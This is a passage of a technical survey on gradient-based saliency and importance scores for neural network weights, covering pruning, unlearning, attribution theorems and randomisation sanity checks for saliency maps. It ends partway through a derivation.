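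Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x, w) / ∂wᵢ)²]

Here p(y | x, w) is the probability that the network assigns to output y for input x. The average E is over inputs from the data and outputs drawn from the network's predictions. Many programs use the true labels instead, and Fᵢ then becomes the mean squared gradient of the usual classification loss.

The Fisher value Fᵢ is an average of squared gradients, so it can stay large at the end of training, when the average gradient is close to zero. If two examples give gradients of +3 and −3, their mean is 0 but their mean square is 9. If the network's probabilities are correct, Fᵢ equals the expected curvature, and ½ · Fᵢ · wᵢ² can replace the score in Optimal Brain Damage.

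Fisher values can also show which weights to protect. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, trains a network on a new task and adds a penalty for moving away from the old weights wᵢ*:

(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from this constant factor, the penalty is a quadratic estimate of how much changing the weights will hurt performance on the old task. Weights with low Fisher values can change with little penalty.

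The same Fisher values can identify which weights to shrink for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows the effect of certain data, a class or a concept. Selective synaptic dampening (2023) computes the values once on the data to be forgotten and once on all the training data. It shrinks a weight if the first value is more than a chosen multiple of the second. With the scaling constant set to 1, a weight whose Fisher value is ten times as large on the data to be forgotten shrinks to a tenth of its size.

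### Back to the first derivative

The first-order estimate looks useless for a trained network, because the average gradient is close to zero. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, made it useful by taking absolute values before averaging over examples. They removed whole feature maps, since deleting scattered weights may not make a network faster on ordinary hardware. For a feature map with activations h₁ to h_M, the score on one example is

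| (1/M) · Σₘ hₘ · ∂C/∂hₘ |

where C is the loss. The final score is the average over examples.

Averaging absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling across examples, much as squaring does for Fisher information. If the activation-times-gradient term is normally distributed across examples with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean of its absolute value is about 0.8σ. The score therefore estimates how much removing a feature map would change the loss on a typical example, whether up or down, rather than how much it would change the average loss.

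To check the ranking, Molchanov and colleagues trained VGG-16 further to recognise bird species, then removed each of its 4,224 feature maps, one at a time. Within layers, the rank correlation between their first-order score and the absolute change in loss averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for the size of the weights. Across layers, the first-order score's correlation was 0.14, because gradients differ in scale from layer to layer. Dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer raised the across-layer correlation to 0.73. On AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on ImageNet, Optimal Brain Damage did better, reaching 0.72 across layers against 0.55 for the first-order score after the same correction.

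Even exact measurements of single removals can mislead when many removals are combined. Molchanov and colleagues compared pruning feature maps by the signed change in loss with pruning by its absolute value. The signed version, which first removes feature maps whose removal lowers the loss, gave lower accuracy. Each removal helped on its own, but together these large changes made the network unstable.

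### A switch on each weight

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) pruned networks before training, when the gradient is far from zero and the weights are still random, so their size is unrelated to the task. It gave each weight wⱼ a switch cⱼ, as Mozer and Smolensky had suggested for connections, and replaced wⱼ with cⱼwⱼ. The effect of removing the weight is the difference in loss between cⱼ = 1 and cⱼ = 0.

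SNIP avoids measuring that difference for every weight by letting the switch vary continuously and taking the derivative at cⱼ = 1. By the chain rule, with uⱼ = cⱼwⱼ as the value the network actually uses,

∂L/∂cⱼ = (∂L/∂uⱼ) · (∂uⱼ/∂cⱼ) = (∂L/∂uⱼ) · wⱼ

At cⱼ = 1, uⱼ equals wⱼ, so the result is weight times gradient. SNIP takes its absolute value and divides by the total:

sⱼ = |wⱼ · ∂L/∂wⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖ · ∂L/∂wₖ|

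The division doesn't change the ranking. The program keeps as many of the highest-scoring weights as the user wants, permanently sets the rest to zero, and trains the ones it kept.

The switch changes a weight by a percentage, whereas the plain gradient describes a change by a fixed amount. Before the division, a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 has a SNIP score of 0.05, and a weight of 1 with a gradient of 0.2 has a score of 0.2. SNIP therefore ranks the second weight higher, while the plain gradient ranks the first higher.

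Because SNIP takes the absolute value, it also keeps weights whose removal would lower the loss according to the first-order estimate. Lee and colleagues reasoned that any weight with a strong effect on the loss, good or bad, is useful for training. This makes sense before training, when the weight's value has yet to be adjusted.

The method needs only one batch of about 100 examples. On handwritten digits, removing 99% of the weights of a small convolutional network raised its error from 0.9% to 1.1%. Removing 97% of the weights of a larger network for small colour photographs lowered its error from 8.26% to 8.00%. However, the score depends on how the user sets the random starting weights. For one type of recurrent network, the average error after pruning and training was 47.6% with a simple random start and 1.8% with a start that kept signals at a similar scale throughout the network.

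Lee and colleagues also drew the surviving first-layer weights as images. When the batch contained only one digit, these weights traced its shape, and Lee and colleagues took this as evidence that SNIP finds the connections that matter. A simpler partial explanation is that the gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so if blank pixels are zero, the weights attached to them score zero whatever the task.

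*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) credits the criterion to a paper earlier than SNIP. It uses the same formula to find circuits, which are small parts of an image network that are enough to compute one feature.

### Which filters caused a mistake

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, carried the idea of a saliency map over from inputs to weights. They wanted to know which parts of an image classifier were responsible when it got a particular image wrong. Their starting point was the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, with weights in place of pixels. For an image x with true label y, each weight scores

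s(x, y)ᵢ = |∂L(x, y)/∂wᵢ|

The images have to come from outside the training set because a trained network's gradients are close to zero on the images it has learned.

Single weights mean little to a person, but the filters of a convolutional network often respond to recognisable things, such as edges or textures. Levin and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over the weights in each filter k, to get s̄(x, y)ₖ. Across the ImageNet validation set, filters in early layers scored higher on average than those in later layers, so they compared each filter with its own usual behaviour:

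ŝ(x, y)ₖ = (s̄(x, y)ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's score over a validation set. Suppose one filter averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and scores 11 on this image. Another averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and scores 2 on the same image. The standardised scores are 0.5 and 5, so the second filter ranks far higher although its gradient is much smaller.

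They tested the scores in two ways on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. First, for each ImageNet validation image that the network misclassified, they switched off the most salient filters by setting their weights and related biases to zero. Switching off the 100 most salient filters reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters and no effect for the 100 least salient. Confidence in the true class rose most with about 20 filters off. The share of these images that the network classified correctly peaked at 12% with about 30 filters off, then fell as more were switched off.

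These results show that the top filters strongly affect the prediction. They are weaker evidence that those filters cause the network's mistakes, because switching off the most salient filters also lowered the network's confidence on images it had classified correctly, and 88% of the mistakes remained even at the best setting.

The second test adjusted filters instead of removing them. It took one gradient step, changing only the chosen filters, separately for each of more than 10,000 misclassified images. Changing the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as changing the whole network.

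They compared this with changing random filters and the least salient ones, after scaling up the smaller gradients so that every group moved by a similar amount. The salient filters still had an advantage on the image itself, because their gradients were unusually large and, for steps of equal length, the loss falls faster along a larger gradient.

The effect on other images is better evidence. For each image, Levin and colleagues searched a separately collected test set for the ten misclassified images with the most similar filter scores. The single step on the first image also corrected more of these neighbours when it changed salient filters than when it changed random or least salient ones. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustments introduced new errors elsewhere.

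The neighbours often shared the same mistake. For a Great Pyrenees that the network took for a kuvasz, a similar white dog, the closest images showed the same confusion or its reverse. Another group contained photographs of beagles and basset hounds with their legs hidden. Leg length is a major difference between the two breeds. Part of this similarity probably comes from how the gradient is computed. The backward pass starts from the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. When the network makes the reverse mistake, that difference has nearly the same size but the opposite sign, and taking the absolute value removes the sign.

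Levin and colleagues then traced the filters back to pixels. They multiplied the scores of the top ten filters by 100 and computed which pixels most affected the distance between the original scores and the boosted ones. For a great white shark that the network misclassified as a killer whale, the map highlighted a seal and a boat. Covering all the most salient areas fixed the error, though covering the seal alone did not. When they pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

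They also tried the method on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, using columns of weights in place of filters. In one example, BERT wrongly completed a sentence about two architects with "actors". Most of the sentences with the most similar scores also stated someone's profession, and in the closest three BERT had also answered "actor" or "actors". They describe these results as preliminary.

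### How unusual is an unusual gradient?

Standardised scores are comparable between filters only if the filters' gradients have similarly shaped distributions. Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, proved that if every filter's score follows a normal distribution, ranking by ŝ is the same as ranking by how improbable each score is. Without that assumption, the two rankings may differ. A score at least four standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 0.00003 under a normal distribution but 0.007 under an exponential one, making it about 200 times as likely.

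Their alternative estimates the probability from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for rare floods and market crashes. For each filter it takes the highest 10% of scores on a validation set and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible curve for the tails of many distributions, to the amounts by which they exceed the threshold T. If n of N scores exceed T, then

P(score > T + x) ≈ (n/N) · (1 + βx/α)^(−1/β)

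where α and β come from the fit. The filter with the smallest probability ranks first.

On ImageNet, both rankings corrected mistakes about equally well, but they chose different filters. The last of ResNet-50's five groups of layers holds about 41% of the filters, but it supplied 73.6% of the original ranking's top 25 and 50.8% of the new one's. Wang and Sato think the bias toward later layers comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is larger in early layers.

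They then tried the much simpler rule of adjusting the filters with the largest gradients in the last group. On ImageNet it beat both rankings by 5 to 10% on every measure, which suggests that part of the original method's success came from choosing late layers. The simple rule had almost no effect when they trained a smaller network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, where the early layers also needed to change. In that test, the extreme-value ranking reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 6%, and the original ranking by only 2%.

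### Choosing which weights to change

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, used the plain gradient to choose which weights to update during unlearning. They compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the data to be forgotten, and build a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight:

mᵢ = 1 if |∂L_forget/∂wᵢ| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

By default the threshold γ is the median, so half the weights get a 1. Only these can change:

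new wᵢ = old wᵢ + mᵢ · Δwᵢ

The updates Δwᵢ come from another unlearning method. For classifiers, Fan and colleagues mostly used random labelling, which trains the network to give wrong labels to the images it should forget, along with further training on the images it should remember.

SalUn doesn't multiply the gradient by the weight. This suits its purpose, because it adjusts the chosen weights instead of deleting them, and the gradient measures how the loss responds to a small adjustment. With a median threshold, SalUn selects half the weights regardless of how much the network has to forget, so the scores determine only which half. Unlike Levin and colleagues, SalUn doesn't correct for differences in gradient size between layers, and rescaling the weights can change a plain gradient even when the network's outputs stay the same.

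Fan and colleagues tested the rule by making a classifier forget a random 10% of its training images and comparing it with a network retrained from scratch without them. They measured accuracy on the forgotten, remaining and test images, and how well an attacker could tell whether an image had been in the training set. Across these four measures, SalUn differed from retraining by an average of 1.15 percentage points, compared with 7.15 for random labelling without the mask. It took under 3 minutes, while retraining took 43. Nearly all the improvement over random labelling was on the attack measure, where the gap fell from 24.47 points to 1.51. The gap in accuracy on the forgotten images was about the same with and without the mask.

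Fan and colleagues also applied the rule to image generators. For both kinds of model, comparing the score-based mask with a random mask of the same size shows how much the scores help.

In the table, w is a weight, a is an activation, g is the derivative of the loss with respect to w or a, whichever the rule scores, h is a second derivative, and abs is the absolute value.

| Rule | Formula | Order of approximation | Derivative of | Purpose |
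|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeletonization | −a·g | First | Error, by a switch on each unit | Remove units |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½·h·w² | Second, diagonal only | Loss, twice, by each weight | Remove weights |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | w² / (2·[H⁻¹]) | Second, full matrix | Loss, twice, by each pair of weights | Remove weights and adjust the rest |
| Diagonal Fisher information | mean of g² | Second, estimated from first derivatives | Log-probability, by each weight | Protect or shrink weights |
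| Taylor pruning | mean of abs(a·g) | First | Loss, by each feature map | Remove feature maps |
| SNIP | abs(w·g) | First | Loss, by a switch on each weight | Remove weights before training |
| Filter saliency | (mean abs(g) − μ) / σ | First, sensitivity only | Loss on one image, by each weight | Find filters behind a mistake |
| Extreme-value ranking | probability of a larger mean abs(g) | First, sensitivity only | Loss on one image, by each weight | Find filters behind a mistake |
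| SalUn | abs(g) ≥ median | First, sensitivity only | Loss on data to be forgotten, by each weight | Choose weights to change |

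## What can be proved about gradient scores

Some weaknesses of gradient scores follow from their formulas alone, so they can be proved for every network that meets the proof's assumptions. These proofs cover methods many users consider the most principled, such as integrated gradients. They also show that networks with identical outputs can receive very different scores.

### Scores that add up can still mislead

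Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide who gets a loan, and someone wants to know whether a higher income would improve their chances. They find that the attribution score for income is positive. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many attribution methods, they can't reliably infer the answer from this score.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values by replacing features with values from a baseline distribution.

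The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Completeness then allows only one possible score, f(x) − f(x′), which depends on the output at the input and at the baseline but not on the slope at either. Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0, and consider three functions:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: t everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 1.5t up to 0.8, then 2 − t | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
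| C: 1 − 0.25t up to 0.8, then t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B have the same score, but increasing the feature above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C are identical when the feature is at least 0.8, but one has a score of 1 and the other has a score of 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction always works. Given any two behaviours near x, they bend each function outside that neighbourhood until both get the same score. Linearity extends the argument to many features. Any rule that uses only the scores must then give the same verdict on both models, so it is wrong about one of them. In statistical terms, let specificity and sensitivity be a rule's worst-case chances of recognising the first and second behaviour. The theorem says that

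specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is what a coin flip achieves.

The proof requires at least part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood, as a black image usually does. It also requires a "moderately rich" class of models, which contains functions that have the behaviour in question near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their slope near x fixes their slope everywhere.

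The result applies to three tasks: telling whether the output responds to small changes in a feature, choosing whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome (recourse), and detecting whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For the first task, the plain gradient is always right in a small enough neighbourhood, by the definition of a derivative. Complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on this task, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input.

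A worst-case theorem does not rule out that the scores may work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the scores by varying the features. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing on recourse and spurious features in almost every case. On some tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input) did much better. On the three image datasets, no method clearly beat guessing.

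Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature rises by up to 0.05. If such a change occurs anywhere, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. The probability that twelve random queries all miss it is at most 0.8¹², or about 7%. If the feature has no effect, the queries will never falsely detect a change. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, they estimate roughly 20,000.

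Integrated gradients satisfy both requirements in the theorem, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Each score in the table above correctly measures how much the output would change if the feature moved to its baseline. The theorem shows that this measurement is not a substitute for knowing how the model behaves near the input.

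### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that guided backpropagation gives a recognisable picture even for an untrained network with random weights. Its sharp outlines of objects therefore don't show that the network has found them.

Their theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. As the number of filters grows, the guided backpropagation map approaches the input image, whichever class the user chooses, while the plain gradient approaches random noise.

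To see why, suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and many random filters (w₁, w₂) are applied to it. A filter's ReLU is on only if w₁ is positive. Among these filters, w₁ has a positive average and w₂ averages zero, so the average filter is a multiple of (1, 0), the patch itself. The filters that respond to a larger patch also average to a multiple of that patch, because their components in other directions cancel.

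The backward pass adds up these filters, each multiplied by the signal that arrives from the class score. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals, so the filters add up to a copy of the patch, and the copies put back in place reproduce the image. Ordinary backpropagation also keeps negative signals, which cancel the positive ones on average and leave noise.

This works with a realistic number of units when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the whole image, gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

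For trained networks, Nie and colleagues have only an approximate argument. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the guided map recovers only part of the image. It recovers nearly the same patches for every class, because the later layers combine them in similar ways. Their measurements on a trained VGG-16 fit this account. Over 10,000 images, switching between two random classes changed the plain gradient map far more than the guided one. When they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", the gradient map changed markedly, but the guided map stayed almost the same.

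A guided map of a trained network can therefore show which patches pass through the convolutional layers, but it is poor evidence of why the network chose one class over another. The proof is not evidence against the plain gradient, whose noisier map does depend on the class.

### Same probabilities, different gradients

Most classifiers turn their class scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

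pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every class score doesn't change the softmax probabilities for any input, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator. But it changes the gradient of each class score by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

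Suppose a classifier has two inputs and the class scores z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = 0. The gradient of z₁ is (2, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ matters. Adding 10x₂ to both scores changes the gradient of z₁ to (2, 10), so x₂ now looks five times as important as x₁, although the class probabilities still do not depend on x₂.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) added up the activations in the top left corner of VGG-19's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. Grad-CAM maps of the class scores then highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps of the probabilities didn't change. Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the term has no effect on the loss.

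The gradients of the probabilities and of the usual classification loss avoid this problem, but they shrink towards zero when the network is confident. The gradient of the difference between two class scores also avoids it, because g cancels in the subtraction. This gradient explains why the network prefers one class to another, which is often what people want to know.

The proof shows that a class score's gradient can be meaningless, but not that it usually is. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why ordinary networks give sensible-looking maps when nothing in the loss requires it. They suggest treating exp(zᵢ) as an estimate, up to a constant, of an image's likelihood given class i. The gradient then shows how to make the image more typical of class i, and the maps look sensible if the network has partly learned what images of that class look like.

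To test this, they trained networks on small photographs in 100 classes, adding a term to the loss that either improved or worsened the implied estimate. Maps from the improved network were better for finding pixels that could be removed without reducing accuracy. Even for an ordinary network, they were better for this than that network's own gradients. This supports the idea that a clear map may reflect general knowledge of images more than the reasons for a decision.

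### A large weight on a feature with no signal

A score can describe a model perfectly and still mislead people about the data. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse this with a two-variable linear model that Stefan Haufe's group introduced in 2014. In a simple version, the target y is 1 or −1, d is a disturbance unrelated to y, and the two inputs are

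x₁ = y + d
x₂ = d/2

The second input carries no information about y, and a model that sees only x₂ can do no better than chance. Yet the best model is

f = x₁ − 2x₂ = y

It gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, because it uses x₂ to subtract the disturbance. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

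The gradient of f is (1, −2), so the plain gradient ranks the suppressor, x₂, first. With y = 1 and d = 4, the inputs are 5 and 2, and both gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline give scores of 5 and −4. Ablation also makes x₂ look important, because setting it to zero changes the output from 1 to 5.

In a version where both inputs contain noise, Wilming and colleagues show that the ratio of the second weight to the first is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The weight on the second input, which is uninformative, can therefore be any number of times larger in magnitude than the first. Most of the methods they studied gave the uninformative input a nonzero score.

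The methods that gave x₂ a score of zero all used statistics of the data in addition to the model. One of them, Pattern, computes the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the example, the output is y, which is unrelated to x₂, so the covariance is zero.

The gradient is correct here, since the model does respond to x₂ when x₁ stays fixed. In the world, though, the two inputs change together. If d rises from 4 to 6, the inputs become 7 and 3 and the output is still 1. A high score for age or sex may therefore mean that a model discriminates on that attribute, or that it adjusts another input for the attribute's effect, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

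The example is limited because it is linear and its suppressor is entirely unrelated to the target. Wilming and colleagues expect real suppressors to carry a little signal about the target, in which case it isn't clear what the correct score would be.

### When a small change redraws the map

Two images that look the same and get the same prediction can have very different saliency maps. Srinivas and Fleuret cite several papers from 2019 and 2020 that show this. Sarpong and Commey report that such manipulation can produce almost any map with a negligible effect on the prediction.

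The explanation is curvature. For a smooth function with gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H, a small change δ in the input gives

change in output ≈ g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ
change in gradient ≈ Hδ

If the output has zero slope and second derivative k in some direction, a step of length r in that direction changes the output by about ½kr² and the slope by about kr. With k = 200 and r = 0.01, the output changes by about 0.01 and the slope by about 2. Because the change in output is proportional to the square of the step length, a small enough step can leave the prediction almost unchanged while still changing the gradient noticeably.

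Srinivas and Fleuret give the extreme case of adding a tiny, rapid ripple ε·sin(mx) to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001, but its slope swings between 1 and −1 whenever x moves by about 0.003. Such changes can add up across thousands of pixels.

In a ReLU network, many small, closely spaced jumps in the gradient have much the same effect as strong curvature. Integrated gradients offer partial protection because their scores must keep the same total if the outputs at the input and the baseline stay the same, but the scores of individual pixels can still change.

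*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes networks with stable predictions near an input from networks with stable attributions there. It cites work that links the two kinds of stability through Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change. If the slope of the output is at most L, the gradients at any two inputs differ by at most 2L. Making the gradient maps of nearby inputs similar also requires a limit on the slope of the gradient. If that limit is K, a step of length r changes the map by at most Kr.

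Each map still shows the true derivatives at its own image. But it may describe only a tiny region around that image, and it doesn't show how large that region is.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

A similar problem arises for weights because different weights can define the same function. For any positive c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels this change, so the network's outputs stay the same.

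The gradients don't. Let w be an incoming weight and u = cw its new value. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂u = (1/c) · ∂L/∂w

so the gradient shrinks by the factor that the weight grows by. For an outgoing weight, the reverse happens. In both cases, the factors cancel in the product:

u · ∂L/∂u = w · ∂L/∂w

The small network from the start of the report, with input 2 and output w₂·max(0, 2w₁), shows the effect. Here the derivatives are those of the output:

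| c | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Gradient of w₁ | Gradient of w₂ | Weight times gradient, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.6 | 3 |

Ranking by absolute gradient puts w₂ first when c = 1 and w₁ first when c = 0.1, although the two networks compute the same function.

Gebhart, Saxena and Schrater (2021), in *A Unified Paths Perspective for Pruning at Initialization*, write the output of a ReLU network without biases as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each active path contributes its input value multiplied by every weight along the way. A path through a hidden unit uses exactly one of its incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights, so the factors c and 1/c cancel.

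Rescaling therefore doesn't change SNIP scores. It doesn't change the Optimal Brain Damage score either, because the second derivative shrinks by a factor of c² while the squared weight grows by the same factor. It does change rankings based on weight size alone and the absolute gradient that SalUn uses to build its mask. The filter scores of Levin and colleagues are partly invariant. Comparing a filter with its own average cancels the factor for the rescaled filter, but not completely for filters in the next layer, where only some of each filter's weights change.

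Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the absolute gradient still correctly predicts which weights a training step would change most. Training also doesn't choose c at random, and the proof doesn't establish how distorted the rankings are in real networks.

### Equal totals and empty layers

Weight times gradient has a weakness of its own, which follows from the same invariance. Since the loss doesn't depend on c, its derivative with respect to c must be zero. Working out this derivative at c = 1 for a unit without a bias gives

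Σ (incoming w · ∂L/∂w) − Σ (outgoing w · ∂L/∂w) = 0

The scores of the weights into a hidden unit therefore have the same total as the scores of the weights out of it. If the unit has a bias, the incoming total includes the bias's score. Adding up all the units in a layer shows that, in a plain network without biases, every layer of weights has the same total score.

A layer with many weights must divide that total among all of them. A digit classifier with 784 input pixels, 100 hidden units and 10 classes has 78,400 weights in its first layer and 1,000 in its second, so the average score is about 78 times lower in the first layer. If someone keeps only the 794 highest-scoring weights, which is 1% of the total, and the scores within each layer are fairly even, then all the remaining weights will be in the second layer and the output will no longer depend on the image.

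Tanaka and colleagues analysed this failure, known as layer collapse, in 2020, and Gebhart and colleagues list it as a risk for SNIP. For SNIP, the argument shows only a tendency, because SNIP ranks scores by absolute value, while the equal totals apply to signed scores. If large positive and negative scores cancel in one layer, its absolute scores can be large even though its total is small.

A remedy also follows from the equation. Using scores that are all positive, Tanaka and colleagues prune a few weights at a time and recompute the scores after each round. Every layer's scores have the same total, so as a layer loses weights, the average score of the remaining ones rises and they become less likely to be pruned. A simpler safeguard is to prune a fixed share of each layer. The result casts doubt on comparisons between layers of different sizes, but not on rankings within a layer.

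### At the bottom of the loss

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient averaged over the training examples is zero for every weight, since otherwise a small enough step against the gradient would lower the loss. Weight times the averaged gradient is therefore zero too. Any ranking these scores give in practice comes from incomplete training or from the choice of examples.

Many people train with weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)·Σw² to the loss. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the gradient of the original loss is −λw. Its absolute value is λ|w|, and the absolute value of weight times gradient is λw². Both scores then rank the weights by absolute value, which can be done without computing a gradient.

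Scores on part of the training data don't vanish, but they have a surprising property. Suppose a network without weight decay is at a minimum, and someone wants it to forget 10% of its training examples. The overall gradient is zero, so

0.1 · ∂L_forget/∂w + 0.9 · ∂L_keep/∂w = 0

and the gradient on the examples to forget is −9 times the gradient on the others. The absolute gradients on the two sets therefore rank the weights in exactly the same order. At an exact minimum, SalUn would build the same mask from the data it should remember as from the data it should forget. A high score would mark a weight that the two sets pull in opposite directions, not one that serves only the data to be forgotten.

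Real networks don't reach an exact minimum, so the two masks will differ somewhat. The proof also doesn't apply to SNIP, which scores weights before training, or to gradients on new images, which Levin and colleagues used. It generally doesn't apply to scores that square the gradients or take their absolute values for each example before averaging, either. Those scores vanish only if the gradient is zero on every example, which can nearly happen when a large network fits its training data almost perfectly.

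## Randomisation tests of saliency maps

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, then destroying what the network learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The second trains another network of the same design on the same images with shuffled labels. Both tests compare the new maps with the original ones, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the correct map would look like.

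### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues mainly used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomises a trained network's weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the layer that computes the class scores and continues towards the input until every learned weight has been replaced, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. Layer-by-layer randomisation replaces one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, to show which layers a map depends on.

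The paper compared maps using four measures. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels when ranked by score. One used signed scores and the other used absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. The fourth compared edge directions in each part of the two maps. As a check, the paper also compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

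The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did, so these methods passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. This fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input. In one example, a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays gave a guided backpropagation map virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights.

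The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on how similarity was measured. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 10 and 10, and two random networks have these gradients:

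| | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.7 | 0, 0, 2, −7 |
| Second network | −0.1, 0.9, −0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0, −6, 4 |

The maps from the trained and randomised networks show the same bright shape, although their gradients are unrelated and the signs of their scores differ. Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that integrated gradients pass the randomisation test if the signs are kept. Comparing signed scores is fairer for someone who uses the numbers, because the scores add up to the change in output only with their signs. But someone who looks at a heat map mostly sees the outline, which would look much the same for a random network.

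### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks predicted more than 95% of the training labels correctly. They could do this only by memorising the labels, and did no better than chance on new images.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
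| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |

Guided backpropagation's maps changed when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still looked like plausible explanations. A person who saw only the shuffled-label map might not notice anything wrong.

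### Comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

They explain this with a network that has a single 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU at each position and an output that adds up all the activations. Away from the border, the derivative for pixel (i, j) is

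∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

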